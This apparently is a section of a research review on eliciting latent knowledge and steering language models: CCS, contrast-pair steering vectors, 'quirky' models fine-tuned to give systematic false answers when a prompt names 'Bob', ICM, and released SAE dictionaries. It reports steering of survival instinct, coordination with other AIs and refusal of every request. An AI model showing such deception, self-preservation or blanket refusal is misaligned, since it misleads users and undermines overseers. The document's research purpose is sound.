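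Zou and colleagues also compared several ways of finding a direction, using scenarios that were more or less pleasant. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, was best at predicting which scenario was more pleasant, but adding its direction to the activations barely changed what the model wrote. Subtracting the average activation of one group from that of the other worked best overall. This method uses labels and is even simpler than PCA.

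### A steering vector in two dimensions

Subtracting averages has become a common way to make steering vectors. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, applied it to multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which shows the behaviour of interest. They attached each answer's letter to the question, recorded the activation at the letter, and calculated

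*v* = average of (*x*⁺ − *x*⁻)

Here *x*⁺ comes from the answer that shows the behaviour and *x*⁻ from the other one. To see what the average removes, suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first depends mostly on whether the letter is A or B, and the second mostly on whether the answer is sycophantic.

| Question | Sycophantic answer | *x*⁺ | *x*⁻ | *x*⁺ − *x*⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (3, 2) | (−3, 0) | (6, 2) |
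| 2 | B | (−3, 3) | (3, −1) | (−6, 4) |

The average of the two differences is (0, 3). The letter cancels because the sycophantic answer is A once and B once, and only sycophancy remains. To make the model more sycophantic, a researcher adds this vector to its activations while it writes, so (1, −1) becomes (1, 2). Subtracting the vector gives (1, −4) and should make the model less sycophantic. With question 1 alone, the vector would be (6, 2) and would mostly push the model towards the letter A.

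This calculation requires the researcher to know which answer is sycophantic. A researcher who doesn't know could still subtract B from A in each pair, as CCS subtracts "No" from "Yes". The differences would be (6, 2) and (6, −4). Their average, (6, −1), mostly reflects the difference between the letters. CCS's normalisation subtracts this average, leaving (0, 3) and (0, −3). PCA then finds the same direction as before, but can't determine which end of it means "sycophantic".

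The unlabelled version depends on the sycophantic answer being A about as often as B. If it were A both times, the differences might be (6, 2) and (6, 4), and subtracting their average, (6, 3), would leave only (0, −1) and (0, 1). That would remove most of the sycophancy along with the letter. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports this kind of problem for CCS and other unsupervised methods based on contrast pairs. Burns and colleagues had balanced the true and false answers in their datasets, which requires labels. A researcher couldn't check the balance on questions nobody can answer.

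### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat. They compared the steering vector with a system prompt, a standing instruction that told the model to show the behaviour, and also used both together. These are the average probabilities that the 13-billion-parameter model gave to the answer showing the behaviour, on 50 new questions for each:

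| Behaviour | Neither | Steering | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Accepting correction | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

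Steering alone beat the prompt on four behaviours, and adding it to the prompt helped on five. It slightly reduced sycophancy, which it was meant to increase. The comparison favours steering in one respect, because the vector came from labelled questions in the same format as the test, while the system prompt contained only an instruction.

The same study fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on the multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning reached high accuracy on new questions of that kind, and steering added to its effect in both directions on only three of the seven behaviours. On sycophancy, only steering carried over to open-ended questions. Steering also took less compute, with a vector taking less than five minutes to make on one graphics processor, compared with ten minutes on two for fine-tuning.

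Later work found the vectors less dependable than these averages suggest. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2024 test of the same method on two chat models by Tan and colleagues. On a significant share of inputs, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. The vectors generalised best when the model already tended to show the behaviour, which is when they are least needed. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which vectors made from multiple-choice questions transferred only to a limited extent to open-ended text.

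How researchers write the pairs also matters. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average, and none was clearly best, but their vectors often pointed in different directions, and each type often had the opposite of the desired effect on individual examples. Steering worked better when the differences within the training pairs pointed in similar directions. In the two-dimensional example, these differences would all lie close to (0, 3). Researchers can easily check this similarity for warning signs of unreliable steering. The finding also suggests that some behaviours have no single direction for the pairs to reveal.

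In recent comparisons, whether steering beats prompting depends on the task. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) introduces a more elaborate steering method, also abbreviated CCS but different from contrast-consistent search. On AxBench, where prompting had already beaten SAE steering and LoRA fine-tuning, it scored 75% to 151% higher than a plain difference of averages but still lower than prompting. On TruthfulQA and on tests of personality and emotion, it beat prompting on all three models. This may be because AxBench mostly tests whether a model brings up a topic, which is easy to request in words, while an instruction to be truthful does not identify which of the model's beliefs are misconceptions.

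Contrast pairs are therefore useful for steering, but the plain recipe can't generally replace a good prompt. It remains popular because it is easy to use. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares several recipes and adopts the difference of averages because it is simpler and well supported, noting that steering with SAEs has shown no clear advantage in comparable settings. A good contrast is also hard to choose in advance. In AuditBench, one vector made from contrast pairs helped the auditing agent and another misled it.

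### Whether CCS deserves the credit

Representation engineering is so similar to CCS that it appears to derive from it. The PCA variant from Burns and colleagues and the reading method from Zou and colleagues both subtract activations in pairs, take the leading component of the differences and classify new examples by their position along it. Zou and colleagues cite the earlier work for identifying representations of truthfulness through logical consistency, and for showing that models often represent the right answer internally when they give a wrong one.

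They also used CCS as a baseline. On six datasets with the model DeBERTa, their method averaged 82% and CCS 69%. The gap probably comes from the prompt, which asks the model to consider a named concept such as plausibility, and from reading the activation at that concept's own word. In a separate test on pleasant and unpleasant scenarios, leaving out the prompt greatly reduced the method's accuracy. Replacing the consistency loss with PCA is a less likely explanation, because Burns and colleagues had found PCA slightly worse than CCS on DeBERTa.

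However, Zou and colleagues do not name CCS as the source of their pairs, and the idea of subtracting paired representations predates CCS. In 2013, researchers showed that arithmetic on word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words, can solve some analogies. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues found a direction for gender by subtracting the vectors for pairs such as "she" and "he" and applying PCA to the differences. Burns and colleagues describe their PCA variant as "similar in spirit" to this work, except that theirs needs no labels.

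Steering vectors have a separate documented history. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and added it to the model's activations, a method called activation addition. They trace the idea to word-embedding arithmetic and to image models, where researchers had found a direction that makes faces smile. Their discussion of related work does not mention CCS. They describe Zou and colleagues' work as following theirs. Zou and colleagues cite activation addition and compare their own methods with a variant of it.

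The clearest link between CCS and steering is *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which Turner and colleagues say was developed independently of activation addition. It cites Burns and colleagues among the advances in understanding language models. Like CCS, it finds directions for truth, but it uses questions and answers that people have labelled. It then shifts activations along those directions. The pairs in the Llama 2 study look even more like those of CCS, since they attach both possible answers to the same question. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge activation addition, *Inference-Time Intervention* and Zou and colleagues as related work, but don't mention CCS in that discussion.

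A defender of CCS can fairly claim that it influenced later work. Later researchers read and cited the 2022 results, and work can have an important influence without being listed as a source for a particular step. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a 2025 survey, even describes the field in terms of contrasting pairs of inputs.

A sceptic can reply that this credits CCS with something it did not introduce. Subtraction and PCA came from earlier work, activation addition has its own history, and the consistency loss that gave CCS its name has mostly disappeared. On steering, the documented evidence favours the sceptic. The case that CCS influenced later work is stronger for reading truth from activations, where the procedures are most alike and the later researchers cite the CCS paper.

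The most plausibly original part of Burns and colleagues' method was making pairs without knowing which answer was right, and much of the later work gave this up. Someone making a steering vector for sycophancy, for example, has to know what sycophancy is and which answer shows it. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that most steering research relies on contrasts that people write around an explicit answer label, and warns that these can capture shortcuts instead of the intended behaviour. Zou and colleagues stayed closer to the original aim. They preferred unlabelled examples, partly because human labels could introduce bias when a model knows more than people do, but they too named the concept in the prompt, and they checked the result on questions with known answers.

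Activation addition and representation engineering appeared in August and October 2023, before Farquhar and colleagues published their proofs that December, so researchers did not turn to contrast pairs to rescue CCS. The success of contrast pairs in steering models also does little to weaken the refutation, because a vector for a behaviour people can already recognise does not reveal what a model knows about a question people can't answer.

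## Consistency methods as baselines for probing

CCS remains in use mainly as a baseline. Researchers who propose a new way to read truth from activations often compare it with CCS, as Zou and colleagues did even before the refutation. This is a much more modest use than finding out what a model knows, and CCS can serve as a baseline even if every new method outperforms it.

### Models that make errors on cue

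Burns and colleagues did not have a test with models that give false answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built one in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In addition problems, for example, Bob's answer is the true sum with its first digit raised by one, so a model answering as Bob accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 68. They made 96 of these "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 datasets.

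In the main experiment, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers only on easy questions, and the model is truthful only there. The score is

share of gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor, 0.53 on average, comes from a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers. The ceiling, 0.87, comes from a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 therefore recovers half the gap (0.17 / 0.34).

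| Probe | Activations it reads | Trained with labels | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Contrast pairs | Yes | 0.75 |
| Difference of averages | Contrast pairs | Yes | 0.72 |
| Difference of averages | End of the question | Yes | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression | End of the question | Yes | 0.68 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | End of the question | Yes | 0.60 |
| CCS | Contrast pairs | No | 0.54 |
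| PCA | Contrast pairs | No | 0.54 |

CCS and PCA tied for last place. The most useful comparison is between CCS and logistic regression on contrast pairs. Both use the same activations, so the difference of 0.21 between them is a fair estimate of what training with labels adds.

CCS did much worse in the setting it was designed for. An unsupervised method should be able to learn from questions nobody can label, so Mallen and colleagues also trained CCS on all the questions, including Bob's. Its score fell to 0.15 and PCA's to 0.36, even though they used correct labels to decide which end of each direction meant "true". They concluded that the two methods do not benefit directly from being unsupervised. CCS was also sensitive to wording. On Mistral 7B, its score fell from 0.67 to −0.01 when the questions came in many different formats, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only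 from 0.87 to 0.83.

In the study, CCS and PCA did have an advantage over probes trained with labels on a model's later layers, which sometimes learned to predict what the model would say and so repeated Bob's errors. CCS and PCA rarely did this. Their accuracy on Alice's easy questions was also a good guide to their accuracy on Bob's hard ones, so a user would have some warning of a bad probe.

The team included random probes because Fabien Roger had found that some probes with random weights score well once a researcher picks the better of their two directions. Drawing ten million of them confirmed that reasonably accurate ones are fairly common. However, they do not give an exact chance level for CCS, because they read the end of the question and CCS reads the answer.

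### An attempted repair and a transfer to ranking

In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), Laurito, Maiya and colleagues tried to protect CCS from distracting features such as the words "Banana" and "Shed". They average the two activations in each pair, which should cancel whatever depends on the answer. They then cluster the pairs by these averages and apply the usual normalisation to each cluster separately. In a cluster that contains only "Banana" prompts, the combination of "Banana" and "positive" is equivalent to "positive", so the normalisation removes it.

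Laurito and colleagues' method raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral 7B from 0.53 to 0.77 and that of PCA from 0.51 to 0.81 when random words were added to film reviews. Logistic regression with labels reached 0.94. When the prompt included Alice's opinion, CCS improved from 0.56 to 0.77, but PCA hardly changed. Laurito and colleagues generally found that the distractions had less effect than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. They could not reproduce the result with the anti-capitalist Alice on any of the three models they tried, because ordinary CCS was already accurate. They also reported that their method did not make CCS less sensitive to the choice of prompt and does not separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

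Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, applied the idea to ranking tasks, such as ordering countries by size or product reviews by sentiment. A list of eight items gives 28 pairs to compare, so a single ranking can supply enough data to train a probe. Their best version replaced the CCS loss with one that compares three items at a time. Their probes ranked items better than prompting did on two small models, with 100 and 124 million parameters, and about as well as prompting on a model with 7 billion. The evaluation counted a reversed ranking as correct because these probes, like CCS, cannot determine which end of the ranking is which.

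Stoehr and colleagues replied that the criticism of CCS affects their method less, because they mainly want accurate rankings and do not claim to discover knowledge. That is a fair reply for rankings that people can check, but otherwise the probe could still order the items by some other prominent feature without anyone noticing.

### Consistency as a way to choose labels

Consistency returned in a different role in 2025. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for a coherent set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. The researchers then fine-tune the model on those labels or put them in its prompt as examples. The score of a set of labels is

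score = *α* × predictability − contradictions

For each example, ICM shows the model all the other labelled examples and takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives to that example's label. Predictability is the sum of these logarithms. Contradictions are pairs of labels that break a simple rule, such as that two different answers to a problem cannot both be true. The researchers choose *α*, which sets the balance between predictability and contradictions.

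Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. Claim 1 is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and claim 2 is the reverse. Claim 3 is that hacking the tests for a program is more harmless than writing correct code, and claim 4 is the reverse. These are some of the possible labels:

| Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | False | True | No contradictions, and the labels fit the model's idea of harmlessness |
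| True | False | True | False | No contradictions, but the model finds these labels less likely |
| False | True | True | False | No contradictions, but the labels follow no single concept |
| True | True | True | True | Claims 1 and 2 contradict each other, as do 3 and 4 |

The first three rows are equally consistent, so a method that checked only for contradictions could not choose between them. Farquhar and colleagues had proved that CCS has this flaw. The choice among the three rows depends on predictability, while consistency mostly rules out trivial answers like the last row. When the researchers removed the consistency rule, results on TruthfulQA became only moderately worse, but on Alpaca, where the task is to pick the better of two chatbot answers, the search almost always gave every example the same label.

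Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time and repairs any contradictions this creates. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on.

CCS served as one of the baselines. These are the accuracies in percent, with the last column showing the same models fine-tuned on labels from outside:

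| Task | CCS | ICM | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) |
| Recognising misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (one person's labels per example) |

The CCS figures favor CCS in one way, since they use the best-performing layer and direction. But the researchers fine-tuned the language model on ICM's labels, while CCS trained only a linear probe, so part of the gap may come from fine-tuning. A linear probe trained with labels would have shown how much of the gap fine-tuning explains.

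ICM was also about 80% accurate at identifying whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, compared with 60% for human annotators. But it did no better than chance at identifying good poems when the researchers arbitrarily defined them as those that mention the sun. Like CCS, it can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model.

Simpler methods perform almost as well as ICM. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models answer the questions, removed contradictions and fine-tuned the models on the remaining answers. On GSM8K and Alpaca, this almost matched training on correct labels. They also found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA leaked information because it grouped answers by whether they were true. One obviously false answer could then settle the labels of several others, which may explain some of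 ICM's success on that dataset.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM. In their Alpaca run, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. A linear probe they built on the idea of predictability performed about as well as CCS on a few datasets, and often close to a probe trained with labels. This suggests that ICM's large lead over CCS does not come from predictability alone.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such methods work. It treats a set of labels as coherent if it is short to describe, given what the pretrained model has learned. Preferring coherence is like preferring a simple explanation, which helps to avoid overfitting. But a common misconception could also be short to describe.

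### Three stress tests

Both CCS and ICM had done best on convenient data. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built data with three problems they expect in real use. Some of the data contained features more prominent than truth, some had far more examples of one class than the other, and the rest mixed answerable questions with questions that have no correct answer.

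They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, before any training as chatbots. The existing methods were CCS, PCA, a probe trained on easy labelled comparisons of numbers, and bootstrapping, in which a model's answers become the examples in its next prompt. They used bootstrapping in place of ICM because it needs much less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. The baselines were ordinary prompting, prompting with randomly labelled examples, and a random probe. The ceilings were a probe trained on correct labels and prompting with correctly labelled examples. All the probes used activations from the layer where CCS worked best on unmodified maths problems, and each unsupervised probe was scored using the better of its two directions.

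**Distracting features.** In the first test, methods had to identify which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. When the prompt added that a professor favoured one of the answers, chosen at random, most methods' scores fell by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, the drop was less than 5 points with extra punctuation and less than 2 with a change of tense. The team attributes the larger drop to models representing the professor's opinion more prominently than punctuation or tense.

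Two other datasets also had distracting features. On statements by politicians, CCS and nearly all the other methods tracked whether a statement was left-wing, although the prompt was about whether it was factually correct. Only combinations of many PCA directions avoided this. On news comments, every method except bootstrapping tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness.

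**Imbalanced data.** If every solution in the training data is wrong, the normalisation should remove truth along with the label. Surprisingly, CCS and PCA did at least as well with only wrong solutions as with balanced data. With only correct solutions, they did significantly worse, as expected.

A more realistic test used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. With balanced data, CCS reached an AUROC of 0.75 on the smaller model, while the probe trained on easy comparisons reached 0.67. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-comparison probe on the larger model exceeded 0.75, scoring 0.87. That probe had an advantage because it never used the imbalanced data.

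**Questions without a correct answer.** The last dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions. A good method should be confident about the maths and give the opinions scores in the middle. The researchers measured this as

relative confidence = ½Var(*G*) / Var(*X*)

Here *G* is the set of scores for the maths questions, and *X* is an equal mixture of the scores for the maths and opinion questions. If half the maths questions score 1, half score −1, and the opinion questions all score 0, the result is 1. If the opinion questions are split the same way as the maths questions, the result is 0.5. If all the maths questions score 1 and all the opinion questions score −1, the result is 0, because the method has only separated one subject from the other.

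CCS made this last kind of error, largely sorting the examples by subject. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapping came to treat politically liberal opinions as correct. Every method without correct labels for the task scored below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths alone. The probe trained with labels did well, so the activations contained the information needed to tell the cases apart.

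The team also tried combining CCS with easy labelled data, and combining many random probes or PCA directions. Both approaches helped in places, but no method was reliable across the three problems. Cluster normalisation did not noticeably help CCS or PCA with the professor's opinion, the only case on which the team reports testing it. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their data is artificial, especially the mixture of maths and politics. Still, including CCS and PCA in the comparison showed that the tests were hard for new and old methods alike.

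### What a weak baseline is worth

CCS is a weak baseline, so beating it is little evidence that a new method is good. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of detecting false answers on 17 datasets. On Llama 3.2 3B, CCS had an average AUROC of 56.7%, compared with 75.5% for MIND, a newer method that also uses activations. On question answering with the same model, CCS scored 53.8% and perplexity, which is computed only from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, scored 71.2%. A new method could therefore beat CCS by a wide margin and still do worse than perplexity.

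The result also depends on the task and on how carefully researchers train the probe. With Qwen3 8B, CCS scored 73.4% on mathematics, close to the best activation-based method, but 50.9% on tool-calling tasks. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports that CCS training does not reliably reach a good solution on every dataset. A low score may therefore reflect an unlucky training run, which is why Mallen and colleagues trained each CCS probe ten times and kept the one with the lowest loss.

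Random probes and probes trained with labels make a CCS score much easier to interpret. Suppose CCS has an AUROC of 0.65. If random probes often reach 0.63 when researchers choose their direction in the same way, CCS has found almost nothing. If a probe trained with labels reaches only 0.67, CCS does nearly as well as a linear probe can. *OpenHalDet* includes methods trained with labels but no random probe.

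Despite its failure, CCS can also help check whether a finding depends on one type of probe. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) used it this way. Many CCS probes separated true from false answers well at the start of a conversation, but often did worse than chance on the same general questions later in a long one. Unlike ordinary probes, CCS probes are trained without labels, so the instability was not just a side effect of training with labels.

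None of these researchers defended CCS by pointing to its use as a baseline, and its developers do not seem to have done so either. Later researchers compared their own methods with CCS because it was well known, had public code and needed no labels. Mallen and colleagues came closest to a defence when they praised its tendency not to reproduce a model's errors. But they suggested building that tendency into a probe trained with labels, which would give up the main attraction of CCS.

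## Released dictionaries and tools as a reason to keep using them

Researchers keep CCS in their comparisons partly because including it takes almost no resources. SAEs can be very expensive to train, but research groups have already trained and publicly released thousands of them. People may have looked for new uses for SAEs largely because they had already spent heavily on dictionaries or could download them for free, with little regard to the method's merit.

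### The shared stock

The first very large release was Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explain that the high cost of training a full set of SAEs had limited research outside industry. Their dictionaries contain more than 30 million latents in total, though many probably overlap. Training them took over 20% of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 and, according to Google DeepMind (2024), about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, one of the models the SAEs were trained on.

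The team also saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 million gigabytes) of activations. It could then train many SAEs on the same activations. Storing the data on disk for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating it once.

Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025. It adds transcoders, which are related to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. They help researchers trace a computation through several steps. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) that it had stored about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much as before, and trained more than a trillion parameters. The company believed this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

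Other groups have released sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for other models. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes a set for one of Meta's models, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes one that Alibaba's Qwen team built for its own models. The start-up Goodfire released two SAEs that powered Ember, its service for inspecting and steering language models.

| Release | Date | Models | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and part of 27B | Over 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity |
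| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 256 SAEs |
| Goodfire's SAEs | Early 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | One SAE for each model |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3, in five sizes from 270M to 27B | SAEs and transcoders for every layer, and some that span several layers |
| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 14 sets covering every layer, or 544 SAEs |

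Goodfire's larger SAE has been more influential than its place in this table suggests. Jiang and colleagues used it to compare what different models write, and Sheshadri and colleagues used it in AuditBench, where it gave the auditing agent little help.

Researchers can browse many of these dictionaries on Neuronpedia, a website that displays each latent with a description and the texts that activate it. The site began by collecting people's explanations of neurons and later turned to SAEs. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced the release of its code and four terabytes of data. A later update added Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's SAE "by popular demand". Open libraries such as SAELens let researchers load existing SAEs or train their own. Anthropic has also released a library for tracing a model's computations, and people can use it through Neuronpedia.

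### Sunk costs and sound reuse

A sunk cost can't be recovered whether a project continues or stops, so it should not affect the decision. A lab would make the sunk-cost error if it reasoned that it had to find a use for its dictionaries because it had spent a fifth of GPT-3's compute on them. But it is sensible to use an existing dictionary that works, since nobody has to train it again.

Suppose training a dictionary costs 1,000 units, and each use saves 4 units compared with a baseline of equal quality. After *n* uses, the net gain is

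existing dictionary: 4*n*

new dictionary: 4*n* − 1,000

An existing dictionary pays from the first use. Someone who wants to study a new model has to train a new dictionary, which breaks even at 250 uses and pays only after that. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Situation | Training cost still to pay | Saving per use | Uses needed to come out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dictionary already exists | 0 | 4 | 1 |
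| A new model needs its own dictionary | 1,000 | 4 | More than 250 |
| Developers adapt a dictionary from a related model | 100 | 4 | More than 25 |
| A rival method with no training cost already saves 3 units per use | 1,000 | 1 | More than 1,000 |
| The dictionary exists but each use costs more than the baseline | 0 | −1 | Never |

In the last row, the result is the same whether the original training took 1,000 units or a million. The calculation also holds only if the methods perform equally well. SAE classifiers were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests, so already having a trained dictionary was not a good reason to use it for that task.

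Sharing makes new dictionaries easier to justify. If training a dictionary takes 1,000 units and 50 research groups each expect to save 24 units by using it six times, none of them should train one alone. Together they would save 1,200 units, so a company that trains one dictionary and gives it away creates a net benefit of 200. A large public release can therefore be worthwhile even if most of its users would never have trained the dictionary themselves.

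Nobody seems to have published the figures needed for this calculation for a real suite. Jiang and colleagues' SAE method was cheaper than their language-model baselines, but they could download their dictionary for free. Training costs also vary greatly. HypotheSAEs cost very little to train because Movva and colleagues used small SAEs, trained on the texts they wanted to study.

Past investment can explain only some uses of SAEs. HypotheSAEs did not depend on any of the large suites, and a crosscoder that compares two models needs new training for each pair. Free dictionaries are a more plausible reason for using SAEs in audits and in comparisons of what models write, because researchers used existing dictionaries for that work.

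### Evidence that the stock influences research

DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after its team had reported that SAEs did badly at detecting harmful requests. All six people who wrote the technical paper had also signed the earlier post. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say they were responding to a surge of work that used SAEs to study how models carry out complex behaviours, and were encouraged by the research that their first release had made possible. Without this explanation, the new release would look like reluctance to give up on SAEs.

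The earlier supply of dictionaries probably created some of that demand. Researchers use SAEs because good dictionaries are available, and their papers then become a reason to release more. SAEs can become more popular this way without anyone making the sunk-cost error or showing that SAEs beat simpler methods. McDougall and colleagues still listed that comparison as an open problem, asking whether researchers could find practical tasks on which to measure SAEs against simple baselines.

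They had also become more interested in debugging strange behaviour and tracing large circuits than in inventing new SAE designs. They saved compute by reusing their own work. For chat models, they fine-tuned SAEs trained on the base model using chatbot responses, which Smith and colleagues had recommended after their negative results. For dictionaries that span several layers, they started with the single-layer ones.

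The Qwen team went further, arguing that interpretability should become a practical way to control, audit and improve models as well as describe them. They propose checking whether two benchmarks test the same abilities by comparing which latents their questions activate. This needs only one model and its SAE, whereas the direct method is to run many models on every question. When a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the team found a strongly active latent for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the model then answered in English. They also use latents to classify toxic text, write safety training data and reduce unwanted repetition.

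The sunk-cost error is a poor explanation for the Qwen team's release, because the team paid for new dictionaries more than a year after the negative results. A sceptic could still see the release as an attempt to find a use for an existing tool. The team may have been too optimistic about SAEs, but that is a different mistake from trying to justify old spending. Neither the Qwen team nor McDougall and colleagues cite past spending as a reason for their release, so anyone who attributes the releases to it is inferring a motive.

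The scarcity of dictionaries can also be a reason to make more. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained another set for three Qwen3 chat models at Alibaba, arguing that training is expensive and open SAEs are still limited. This is the sharing argument from the example, and it holds only if enough people have a good use for the dictionaries. Their case study steers a model towards refusing every request, harmful or not, which is a reasonable check that the latents affect behaviour but not a use many people need.

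Released dictionaries also affect which models people study. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for instance, relies on Gemma Scope 2 to study Gemma 3. But the critics relied on Gemma Scope, so released dictionaries made the negative results easier to produce too. We can only guess whether any of these researchers would have picked another model or method without a ready dictionary. Some researchers train their own dictionaries. For *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers trained SAEs on two small Qwen3 models with an open library, mostly using its default settings.

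Anyone who reuses a dictionary takes on its flaws. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested 44 released SAEs, including some from both Gemma Scope suites and Llama Scope. By the usual measure, one SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B failed to explain 24% of the variance in the activations. The figure was 30% by a measure limited to what the study counts as content. For a similar SAE at layer 6, the two figures differed by only about one percentage point. A user who checks only the usual measure would miss this difference between the layers.

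Other flaws come from the purpose a dictionary was made for. Goodfire trained its larger SAE only on layer 50, so it may miss whatever is clearer at another layer. The company also removed about 3.5% of the SAE's features, including dead features and those it considered harmful, mostly graphic descriptions of crime. Removing the harmful features makes sense for a commercial product, but an auditor looking for dangerous behaviour might want them.

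### Anthropic's extension of SAEs to whole turns

In June 2026, members of Anthropic's fellows programme were still developing new kinds of SAE. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, write that ordinary SAEs are hard to use for investigating a conversation because they produce a separate set of latents for every token, and many of those latents concern syntax or particular words. If 100 latents are active at each token, a 500-token answer has 50,000 values to interpret.

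They solve this by averaging the activations over a whole turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and training an SAE on the averages. The same answer then produces only 100 values. In one conversation from their test on Qwen 2.5 7B, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant incorrectly answered 95. The most active latents of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active latent of the new SAE concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

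Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged both types of SAE on a set of turns. Given only the active latents, it picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with the new SAE and 95% with the ordinary one, whose latents often contain specific phrases from the text. But when asked which set of latents described the turn more completely, it preferred the new SAE's 77% of the time.

This is some evidence that people keep using SAEs because they have already invested in them, since the project fixes a problem that SAEs create. An auditor who reads the conversation, or has a language model summarise it, doesn't have to deal with 50,000 values. The head-to-head test compares one SAE with another, so it can't show whether either is better than a summary. But Der and colleagues trained new SAEs for the project, so they reused expertise and working habits, not a dictionary. They also give a practical reason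 for the work, which is that Anthropic already uses SAE latents to investigate concerning behaviour. Fixing the faults of a tool one uses is normal engineering, and nothing they write suggests they were trying to save the reputation of SAEs.

### Investors who changed course

Several of the researchers who had invested most in SAEs moved away from them early, which is evidence against the idea that people repurposed SAEs mainly to justify their investment. Seven of the eight researchers who reported DeepMind's negative results had helped build Gemma Scope. Smith and colleagues cite their own and the field's investment in SAEs as their main motivation for testing whether SAEs were worthwhile. DeepMind's team has since moved to a more pragmatic strategy.

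Goodfire had built a product on SAEs, so it had a commercial reason to defend them. But in February 2026 it added a note to *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* saying that it had deprecated its SAE demo and API. AuditBench, which appeared the same month, shows that other researchers were still building on Goodfire's dictionary.

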